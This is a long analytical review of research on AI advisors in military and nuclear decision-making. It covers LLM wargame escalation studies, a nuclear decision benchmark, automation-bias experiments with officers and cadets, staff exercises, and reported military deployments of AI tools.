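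This is suggestive because the explicit objective was the main thing that changed between the second version and the third. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their first two versions also turned out very differently from Payne's games. Their players had no set goals and could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a list, and League and Dawson admit they don't know which of these differences mattered.

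The two explanations are compatible, because a model may have the objective of winning and draw its idea of how states win from its training data. Separating their effects requires changing either the objective or the training data while holding the other constant. One small piece of evidence of this kind favours training data. Touchent, in a study cited by a new nuclear benchmark, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The objective was the same in both languages, but Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is presumably very different from English writing about them.

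The instructions a model receives can affect how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the wargame from an earlier study and substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict LLMs in national security were premature. The result is encouraging for careful users, but if a little added guidance can reduce escalation, a badly worded request may increase it.

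Payne also hypothesises that the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the ones they prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint. This preference held in open-ended games but not when defeat was certain. Even then, GPT-5.2 still limited its strikes to military targets in its rationales. The violent choices made in the 2024 wargame by a version of GPT-4 without this later training fit his hypothesis, but Payne can't test it because he has no access to OpenAI's training records. Panda and Reddie read him as suggesting that this stage makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse of his argument.

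Panda and Reddie's broader objection is that games between models show how models behave but show little about how people would act in a crisis. Payne would accept much of this, since he calls his subject "machine psychology". The objection rules out using such games to forecast what Moscow would do. The games can still help a government assess an AI advisor, because for that purpose it needs to know how the model behaves.

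### A benchmark without a score to win

On 3 December 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI released a much larger test, described in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The model reads a short scenario and recommends what a given country should do. There is no opponent, territory or winner. CSIS and Scale AI had already published a test of seven models on foreign policy in general, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025).

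Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on research about past crises but removing anything that would identify a particular case. Escalation is the subject of 76 scenarios, and the rest are about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from building them. Each scenario has a blank for the country asking for advice. Filling the blanks with different countries, and adding sentences that raise the pressure, produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The options were in a new random order each time.

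In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers call the last two "nuclear options". The models chose one of these in between 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu) and 23 per cent (GLM, another Chinese model). Nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

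This result differs greatly from the headlines about Payne's tournament, although GPT-5.2 was tested in both. Much of the gap comes from how the results were counted, since Payne's rate per choice was between 4 and 11 per cent, and that included the two top threats. Some of the remaining gap may arise because models had nothing to win in the benchmark, as League and Dawson's hypothesis predicts. The benchmark also presents only one question at a time, so a model never has to respond to an opponent's last attack, and this could matter just as much.

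Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent. A model's tendency to escalate did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, all eight models answered no at least 99 per cent of the time. A ministry that tested a model only on crises could therefore be surprised by its advice on a treaty.

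#### The same question, a different answer

Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of its prompts, and most of its nuclear recommendations came from those prompts.

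Some of this variation comes from the models' randomness setting, which the researchers set to 1. A lower setting would probably have produced more agreement, but it would not have made the answers wiser, and it would have hidden how close the alternatives were to being chosen. Nor does agreement guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

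Unstable answers create a problem for organisations that a single leader in a game does not have. If a hypothetical model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five, two departments that asked it the same question would get conflicting answers about 32 per cent of the time, and each could sincerely report its answer as the AI advisor's recommendation. An official who wanted a threat could ask five times and have a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation for it. Agencies could therefore shop for support using one unstable system, whereas earlier arguments about this practice assumed several rival systems.

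An organisation can also make use of the instability in a model's answers. If staff ask the model the same question fifty times and report that it recommended a threat in ten of its answers, the leader learns how much they vary. Staff who ask only once and pass on the answer absorb that uncertainty, in March and Simon's sense, without knowing it exists.

#### Which country is asking

The share of nuclear options depended more on which country the model advised than on the sentences that added pressure. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

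These differences do not prove bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to combine the scenario with what they have learned about each country's public doctrine, which, as Panda and Reddie point out, tends to overstate resolve.

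This could matter most when a model plays the adversary. An American staff that asks an LLM how North Korea would respond may get an answer that makes the country look more aggressive than the facts support. The staff could check by swapping in another country's name, keeping the situation the same, and comparing the answers. If the threat appears only when North Korea is named, they would know to look for other evidence.

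#### Options that were not on the list

The researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "none of the above" added to the choices. Models picked it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. In arms control, they picked it over both cooperation and refusal in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of their answers in the main test, so some of that apparent hostility may have come from having only two choices.

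Reviewers could match most of the alternatives to an original option, so the list of escalation options was probably adequate. Still, this small check suggests that Allison's point about available options also applies to tests of AI models. A model that must choose between bombing and doing nothing will look more warlike than one that can suggest a blockade.

NDM Bench has no human answers, so it can't show whether experts would have threatened nuclear use more or less often than the models, or been more consistent. The researchers left out human answers partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many of them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of which models are fit to advise on nuclear decisions.

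### Leaders without organisations

In the tournament in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), each model reads a briefing, considers it alone and acts, and the action takes effect at once. Payne introduces the tournament with a picture of "President Kennedy and his robot ExComm", but the simulation has no such group of advisers. It also has no generals who can object that the army has no plan for an action, as the Tsar's generals did in July 1914.

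In Allison's terms, the experiment follows the rational actor model. It represents organisational failure only through a rule that makes accidents happen at random. The Vandenberg missile test of 1962 had a cause that someone could have found, which was the test schedule. The game included no such schedule, so a model playing Kennedy could do nothing about it.

A game from June 2026 represented a real government somewhat more closely. In George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia in an Arctic conflict against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The designers made the AI weigh "institutional pressures" along with strategic aims and the risk of escalation. But the AI had to produce a single Russian decision each turn, so institutional pressure was just another factor in that decision. The game had no separate Russian navy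 or foreign ministry pursuing its own interests.

Giving separate copies of a model the roles of defence minister, diplomat and intelligence chief may not fix this, at least with the models of 2024, as the harmonious discussions that Lamparth and colleagues found suggest. The copies share the same knowledge and habits, whatever their roles. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "role collapse" among five ways in which wargames with language models go wrong. Another is escalation through adjudication, which can occur when a model also acts as umpire, so that its output determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules to work out the consequences.

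Matlin argues that no such game should inform military plans or crisis response unless its makers can show that it is safe to use, with evidence that others can check. He would use open-ended games mainly to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. Stress-testing is also the most defensible use of the experiments so far, which can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, an objective or a country's name. They can't show how often a government with an AI advisor would escalate, because analysts, lawyers, planners and a leader would consider the advice before the government acted, and any of them might reject it. There is separate evidence on how often people reject such advice.

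Payne thinks the danger lies in advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". The benchmark is closer to this role than his tournament is, because the model makes a recommendation. But the model is given a finished scenario and a finished list of options. A real staff would first have to filter information and generate options, and might well use an LLM for both. None of these experiments measures what happens when one model's summary is used as the scenario for the next model.

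The experiments do suggest that an organisation's routines would influence an AI advisor through its prompt. Staff rarely write a new request to a computer in an emergency. They are more likely to use a standard prompt written in peacetime, which would be an SOP. It would state the objective, the time available and perhaps the options to consider, all of which may alter the answer. If someone wrote "recommend how to prevail" instead of "recommend how to protect the country's interests", the difference might go unnoticed for years. The planners of 1962 could at least read the word "mobile" in a manual, whereas a minister reading an AI advisor's recommendation would probably never see the prompt used to produce it.

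## How people and staffs respond to AI advice

A model's bad recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it. People can accept a machine's advice when they should have checked it (automation bias) or reject advice that would have helped (algorithm aversion). Researchers have measured both tendencies in individuals by counting how often people change an answer after hearing from an adviser. There is much less evidence on staffs, and most of it comes from exercises that had no comparison group.

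### What people say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers studying at the US Army War College and the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, had each officer read nine descriptions of a fictional war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. He randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the technology's precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

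Civilian deaths affected trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower when deaths were highest than when they were lowest, more than one step on the original five-point scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. International regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Trust did not clearly differ depending on which other countries had adopted the technology.

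The scenario describes a technology on a battlefield, which might operate on the ground, in the air or in space. The technology does not advise anyone, although Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. *Trust but Verify*, his earlier Modern War Institute article, evidently about the same survey, refers to trust "on the battlefield". It mentions nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, so the officers may not be typical even of their own services. Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems.

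The survey therefore shows which features officers say they care about. An officer who claims to distrust AI may still accept its assessment when anxious and short of sleep, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce these conditions of a real crisis.

The experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg on retaliation for accidental killings also measured what people said they would do. Participants were more willing to retaliate when the adversary's weapon used AI. This effect arises from how people judge the enemy and doesn't involve AI advice, so it could occur in a government that had no AI of its own. If officials react the same way, a line in a briefing about how the enemy's weapon worked could affect the response, and the analyst who decides whether to include that line would have some influence over the decision.

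### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied people's choices as well as their attitudes. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

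Participants who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 19 per cent for the least familiar participants, 29 per cent in the middle of the range, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while those who know a little overrate their understanding of it.

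However, switching to an adviser's answer does not by itself show automation bias, because much of the advice was right. Participants had identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so following an adviser was often sensible. There is also little evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Participants who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways, since familiarity was not randomly assigned.

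In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
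| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging automation bias, because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. In those rounds the cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the public. They also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them.

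The last row is doubtful evidence that cadets and the public were equally averse to good advice, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. About 800 of the public's 1,592 rounds must have had correct advice, and they counted 718 rejections. Since the public got about half the practice aircraft right, several hundred of these "rejections" were probably people keeping an answer that was already correct.

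Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' better performance, though they say they can't prove it. Their statistical model gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Attending West Point predicted fewer errors even after they controlled for skill at the task, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but a person's background in AI did not. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Something about the cadets probably made them more careful, but it may have been military discipline or the habit of checking rather than what they had learned about AI.

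Overall accuracy also matters, not just the rate of automation bias. Suppose an officer working alone identifies 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, as the cadets did in practice, and an AI advisor gets 95 per cent right. An officer who always follows the AI will be right far more often than one who always ignores it. But the AI's errors may be concentrated in unusual situations, such as crises. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. A good record in peacetime could therefore leave a staff least vigilant when a situation is new to the AI.

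### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which of the two it contained. After a humanoid robot gave its opinion, they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

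The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and in 61.9 per cent of cases their decision about firing went against their first identification. Their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72.1 per cent at first to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. The results were the same whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again deferred to the robots in most cases, and trusted the most human-looking robot slightly more than the least human-looking one.

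People deferred selectively, keeping correct answers more often than wrong ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent (0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583). Those who resisted the robot had also been more confident beforehand, averaging 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave in.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is accurate because the robot's advice had no basis, but the participants could not know that. The robot had told them that it could process images but might make mistakes, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. It is reasonable for an unsure person to accept a second opinion. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show that people overtrust machines in particular rather than advisers in general.

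The robot's agreement may be a more serious problem for a staff than its disagreement. When the robot endorsed people's first answer, they almost always kept it, and their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, although the endorsement contained no information. An officer who then reported the identification to a superior would sound surer than the evidence justified. This would be uncertainty absorption in reverse, because the officer would lose the doubt before writing the report.

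None of these experiments shows how people respond to AI advice during a real crisis. Having seven seconds to identify a drawing of an aircraft put participants under some pressure, but they risked nothing and had no superior waiting for an answer. In combat, Patriot crews accepted false identifications. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, because the crew disregarded correct information from Aegis, but the confusion over track numbers makes that case less clear than they suggest.

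### Working with an adviser for three months

Most experiments introduce the adviser minutes before it gives advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, by contrast, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 American military cadets to work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, which helped them gather intelligence and check targets in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians (about four million deaths).

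Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot adviser persuaded 48.8 per cent of its cadets and the human adviser 47.6 per cent. The adviser next recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

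The robot and the human look almost equally persuasive, but with groups of 41 and 21, the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet had an adviser, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. They also all heard the two recommendations in the same order. Still, so many reversals suggest that the most recent advice can have a strong effect, even on a question of values. In a real staff, this would give an advantage to whoever decides the order of the agenda.

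Among the studies described here, the cadet study comes closest to a trial that randomly gives crisis staffs an AI advisor. However, it compared one kind of advisor with another, and each cadet answered the dilemma individually. The American experts in the 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues decided in teams, but the researchers compared those teams with language models, not with teams that had an AI advisor.

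Repeated use of an AI advisor may also affect people's judgement when they work without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images or patterns with help from a biased AI and then continued without it. They kept making the AI's characteristic error, and also showed the bias on ambiguous cases. The researchers think the participants had learned a new rule from the AI's mistakes. If analysts do the same, their judgement will not recover immediately when a ministry switches off a faulty advisor. They might even teach the error to their successors, which would make it an organisational routine.

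### What happened when groups used AI

The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, ran a simulated nuclear crisis for analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes three rounds of the same crisis. In the first round, groups relied on ordinary intelligence updates and discussion. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, they kept these and added AI-based warnings, without recommendations, about where bias might enter the decision.

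Participants reported trusting AI selectively, welcoming output that supported what their group already believed and tending to set aside output that contradicted it. One said the AI "confirmed what we were already thinking". Participants also thought that clear graphs made the AI's output look more rigorous, and that an alert could redirect a discussion simply because of when it arrived.

Almost all of this evidence consists of impressions. The report gives no figures for how many people took part, how often groups followed the AI, how long they took or how often they escalated. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from participants knowing the crisis better by then. The workshop can suggest how AI might affect a discussion, but it can't show whether the bias warnings worked.

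Selective trust seems to contradict Holbrook's finding that most people gave way when the robot disagreed. The results may differ because Holbrook's participants were trying to remember a picture they had seen for less than a second, whereas people who work on nuclear policy already have firm views about deterrence and the adversary. Pogrebna and Paul's participants thought that unsure people might use AI as a crutch. If this explanation is right, an AI advisor would have the most influence on technical questions, such as whether a radar track is a missile, and the least on questions about what the enemy wants. No experiment has compared the two kinds of question in the same group.

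#### An error that lasted half an hour

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report more direct observations from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, officers on a course for theatre army staffs planned an operation in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a system made by Scale AI that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first because of problems in an earlier exercise. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked it for a plan.

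The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the team noticed about thirty minutes into play. One member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the flawed plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed needed changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

In the second exercise, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals in response to a simulated Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not just accept its advice. But neither the students nor the AI raised the question of Taiwan, which the instructors considered essential. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't make the creative leap that a new situation demands. One exercise with one model is too little evidence for such a general claim, particularly since the scenario did not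 mention Taiwan and the students missed it too.

Set beside the European workshop, these exercises give a patchy picture of how a staff's work changes:

- **Division of labour.** The Pacific team handed the first draft to the AI and took on the job of finding its mistakes. This is an observed change, though in only one team.
- **Time.** The team needed about half an hour to find the flaw. Nobody timed a similar team without AI, so the net gain or loss is unknown. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a more favourable exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which AI increased the amount of work planners completed and helped novices apply doctrine.
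- **Options.** The AI did not add the missing issue of Taiwan. Neither exercise counted the options that groups considered with and without AI.
- **Dissent.** One officer used the AI's approval to answer a valid objection. The European participants said that objecting becomes socially costly once a group has begun to agree, but many of their groups argued actively. Nobody measured whether AI made people less willing to speak up.

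Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it comes from officers who were still learning to use the system. But the thirty-minute delay is useful for showing how much the length of a crisis matters. A staff could easily recover from it in a two-week crisis, whereas in a missile warning the time to decide would have run out.

### Training, challenge and institutional checks

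Heng's proposed "challenge function" is part of a larger plan to protect governments from automation bias and groupthink. He would teach analysts and political leaders how AI systems work and fail, require staff to question the systems' recommendations, and build both practices into institutions. He bases the plan mainly on past experience with intelligence and defence organisations, so the experiments are a partly independent check on it.

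Training in AI has the weakest support of the three. Heng wants hands-on practice, role-playing games and commissioned fiction, so that officials learn to distrust an impressive answer based on incomplete data. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course could backfire by giving wary officials just enough knowledge to become overconfident. Heng also warns that trained analysts may become complacent. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but their knowledge of AI did not predict who avoided errors. A fair test would assign some officials to the course at random, then give both trained and untrained officials a mix of good and bad advice.

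Practice at the task itself may matter as much. Holbrook's participants resisted the robot when they were confident in their own answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants answered five practice questions, and each additional correct answer lowered the rate at which they switched after AI advice by about one percentage point. The effect is small, but five questions are very little training. An analyst who regularly assesses satellite images without AI would have better grounds for disagreeing with it, and would still have the skill if the system failed.

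Wilcox and Metcalf similarly recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult an AI. This may not be enough, since the Pacific team in their exercise had to start without Donovan and still became attached to Donovan's plan. A stricter version of the rule would have planners write down their own plan first and then compare it with the AI's.

The case for a duty to challenge is stronger, because the group evidence suggests that people look for faults in AI output they dislike and accept output that supports their views. The duty would be most useful when the AI's output supports the senior officer's view, which is also when the people in a meeting are least likely to want a challenge. In the Pacific exercise, such a duty might have required someone to check the plan against the available resources before the team adopted it, and "The machine said it was okay" would not have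 been an adequate answer.

How a challenge is presented also matters. Nearly half of Tossell's cadets changed their answer after one recommendation and changed it again after the opposite one, so a challenger who always speaks last might sometimes win because of the speaking order. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. A staff could do this by putting the AI's recommendation and the best objection on the same page.

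Heng cites Team B, a group of outside experts who reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power in 1976 and eventually led the agency to revise them. The example shows that challengers can change an official assessment, but not that they improve it. Critics have since argued that Team B greatly exaggerated Soviet strength. Judging challengers in an exercise only by how often they changed the AI's advice would reward them even when they made it worse, so the exercise would also need to count how often they rejected sound advice.

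Heng's institutional checks include support from senior leaders, records of who handled an assessment, and review by other agencies or allies. He adds that a red team, an independent group that attacks a plan, loses influence if it is too far from the decision and independence if it is too close. These ideas are plausible, but experiments on individuals can't test them, because rules and colleagues also affect whether mistakes are caught. A rule may leave a careful officer no time to check an assessment, or a colleague may catch a careless officer's mistake.

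Kahn and colleagues argue that if a standard operating procedure (SOP) requires personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, they will follow bad advice even if none of them has automation bias. The fault would lie with the senior officers who approved the procedure, and neither testing operators' judgement nor training them would reveal it. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. One group of teams could work under an SOP that requires them to accept the AI's assessment unless they can disprove it, and another under an SOP that requires independent evidence before they act. Both groups would receive the same advice, some of it wrong, so any difference in their errors would come from the procedure.

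## AI advice in today's armed forces, and the rules that govern it

Armed forces already use AI advisors in real operations, so some of what researchers have had to simulate now happens in actual headquarters. Researchers have described two deployed American systems. Most others are known only from official announcements, which rarely include results, and press reports, which often rely on unnamed officials. Almost all of this evidence concerns conventional war.

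### Targeting and attack prediction

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts satellite images, other sensor data and the positions of friendly units on a shared map. The software also marks possible targets and helps staff pass them to the units that could strike them. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system.

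Staff used to move targets by hand between separate programs. The corps changed this through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which software engineers worked beside the soldiers and altered the program in response to their complaints. Probasco reports that about 20 people could then do targeting work comparable to that of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps also set a goal of deciding whether to accept or reject 1,000 targets an hour.

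That pace leaves little time for checking. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the corps recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven's algorithms.

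These are the clearest published figures on how AI has changed a military staff, but the staffing and pace figures measure output, not accuracy. Part of the difference from 2003 also comes from two decades of improvement in imagery and communications rather than from the software. Still, the corps changed its organisational routines within a few years, using fewer people and merging steps. Allison allowed for such changes when a leader wants them and has money to spend. The corps also rehearsed the new procedure many times before relying on it.

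The other field account is Colonel Thomas Spahr's 2024 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. It describes Raven Sentry, a system that American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing in 2019 to predict insurgent attacks. Troops were leaving, so the officers expected to lose many of their usual sources. The system learned from records of past attacks and looked for similar conditions in weather data, news, social media and commercial satellite images. By October 2020, it was about 70 per cent accurate, roughly the same as human analysts, and much faster. The trial ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

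This accuracy figure is hard to interpret because a warning can prevent the attack it predicts. If a commander sends a patrol and the insurgents call off the attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Raven Sentry also had many earlier attacks to learn from, whereas a nuclear warning system would have none.

### Announcements and wartime reports

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial LLMs to about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available in the military's unclassified systems, while Anthropic's Claude was the only model in the classified ones. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports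 that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks.

Access for three million people shows how widely the Pentagon wants its staff to use LLMs, but it is not evidence that their estimates or plans have improved, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of staff work with and without the platform. Habit may be the main way the platform affects a crisis, because an officer who has drafted routine summaries with an LLM for a year is likely to draft an urgent one the same way.

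*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most specific list of wartime uses. In it, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. ("Department of War" is the Pentagon's new secondary name.) The US military confirmed that it used AI tools in the Iran conflict and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Reuters reported that Claude tools supported operations in that war, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, and Axios reported that they were used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

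These reports show that armed forces now use AI advisors in intelligence and planning. None describes a recommendation that a commander accepted or rejected, so they can't show whether the advice changed a decision. The most detailed public account of wartime AI advice is still the one about the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

### China, Russia and the other nuclear states

Even less is known about other countries. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned models from the company DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The notices show what the Chinese military wants to buy, but neither they nor the researchers' claim shows that its staff use such systems.

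AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's leader, can order a nuclear launch. This is a good reason to doubt that such leaders would delegate decisions to a machine, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI advice would influence them. A leader who makes every major decision personally depends heavily on summaries of reports, which an AI system could write.

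Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system meant to keep retaliation possible if an attack killed the leadership. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States does not. Perimeter was built to transmit launch orders and predates modern AI, so it is not evidence that Russia has an AI advisor. Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made public statements about human control, but these do not describe the systems their nuclear staffs use.

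### What Strategic Command has disclosed

STRATCOM has become more open about using AI, but its statements stay general. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said AI would give a "decision advantage" and allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. He also wanted research into how AI might cause cascading failures or unintended behaviour in nuclear decision processes.

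In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays reprints the passage, which also mentions opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. That wording suggests much of the adoption still lay ahead. A year later Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, wrote that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and helped it to analyse "vast data streams", according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

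Correll's statement weakens the claim that nuclear staffs don't use AI at all. But it doesn't specify the data, the type of AI or the step at which people see its output. "Vast data streams" could mean early-warning data or bomber maintenance records. STRATCOM has published neither error rates nor a standard operating procedure for questioning an AI assessment.

Outside experts disagree partly because they mean different things by AI in nuclear command. AI Frontiers maintains that armed forces are not integrating AI into nuclear decisions. Participants in a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) assumed that AI was already in parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Both claims can be true if AI sorts sensor data or predicts equipment failures but has not given any president strike advice. The roundtable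 distinguished eight uses, including situation monitoring, planning, maintenance and advice to the President. It considered the risk fairly low for research and potentially extreme for decision support.

### Shared sensors, staffs and software

A rule that kept AI out of NC3 but allowed it everywhere else would be hard to apply, because nuclear and conventional work overlap. Detection, planning and presidential conferences all draw on information or people from outside the nuclear forces.

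A sensible change to a conventional military routine could also affect a nuclear one. Satellites that detect missile launches, for instance, serve both strategic warning and theatre warning, where more false reports are acceptable. Suppose engineers trained one model to classify launches for both purposes, then adjusted it to warn sooner after a regional war in which people had died because warnings came late. The adjustment could increase false alarms in strategic warning too, unless the engineers kept a separate threshold for it.

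Staffs overlap as well. Intelligence officers write related estimates of an adversary's intentions for conventional commanders and for the President. This overlap makes Shanahan's warning about unannounced AI output hard to act on, because an LLM's summary of troop movements might enter a presidential conference as the judgement of the regional headquarters that sent it.

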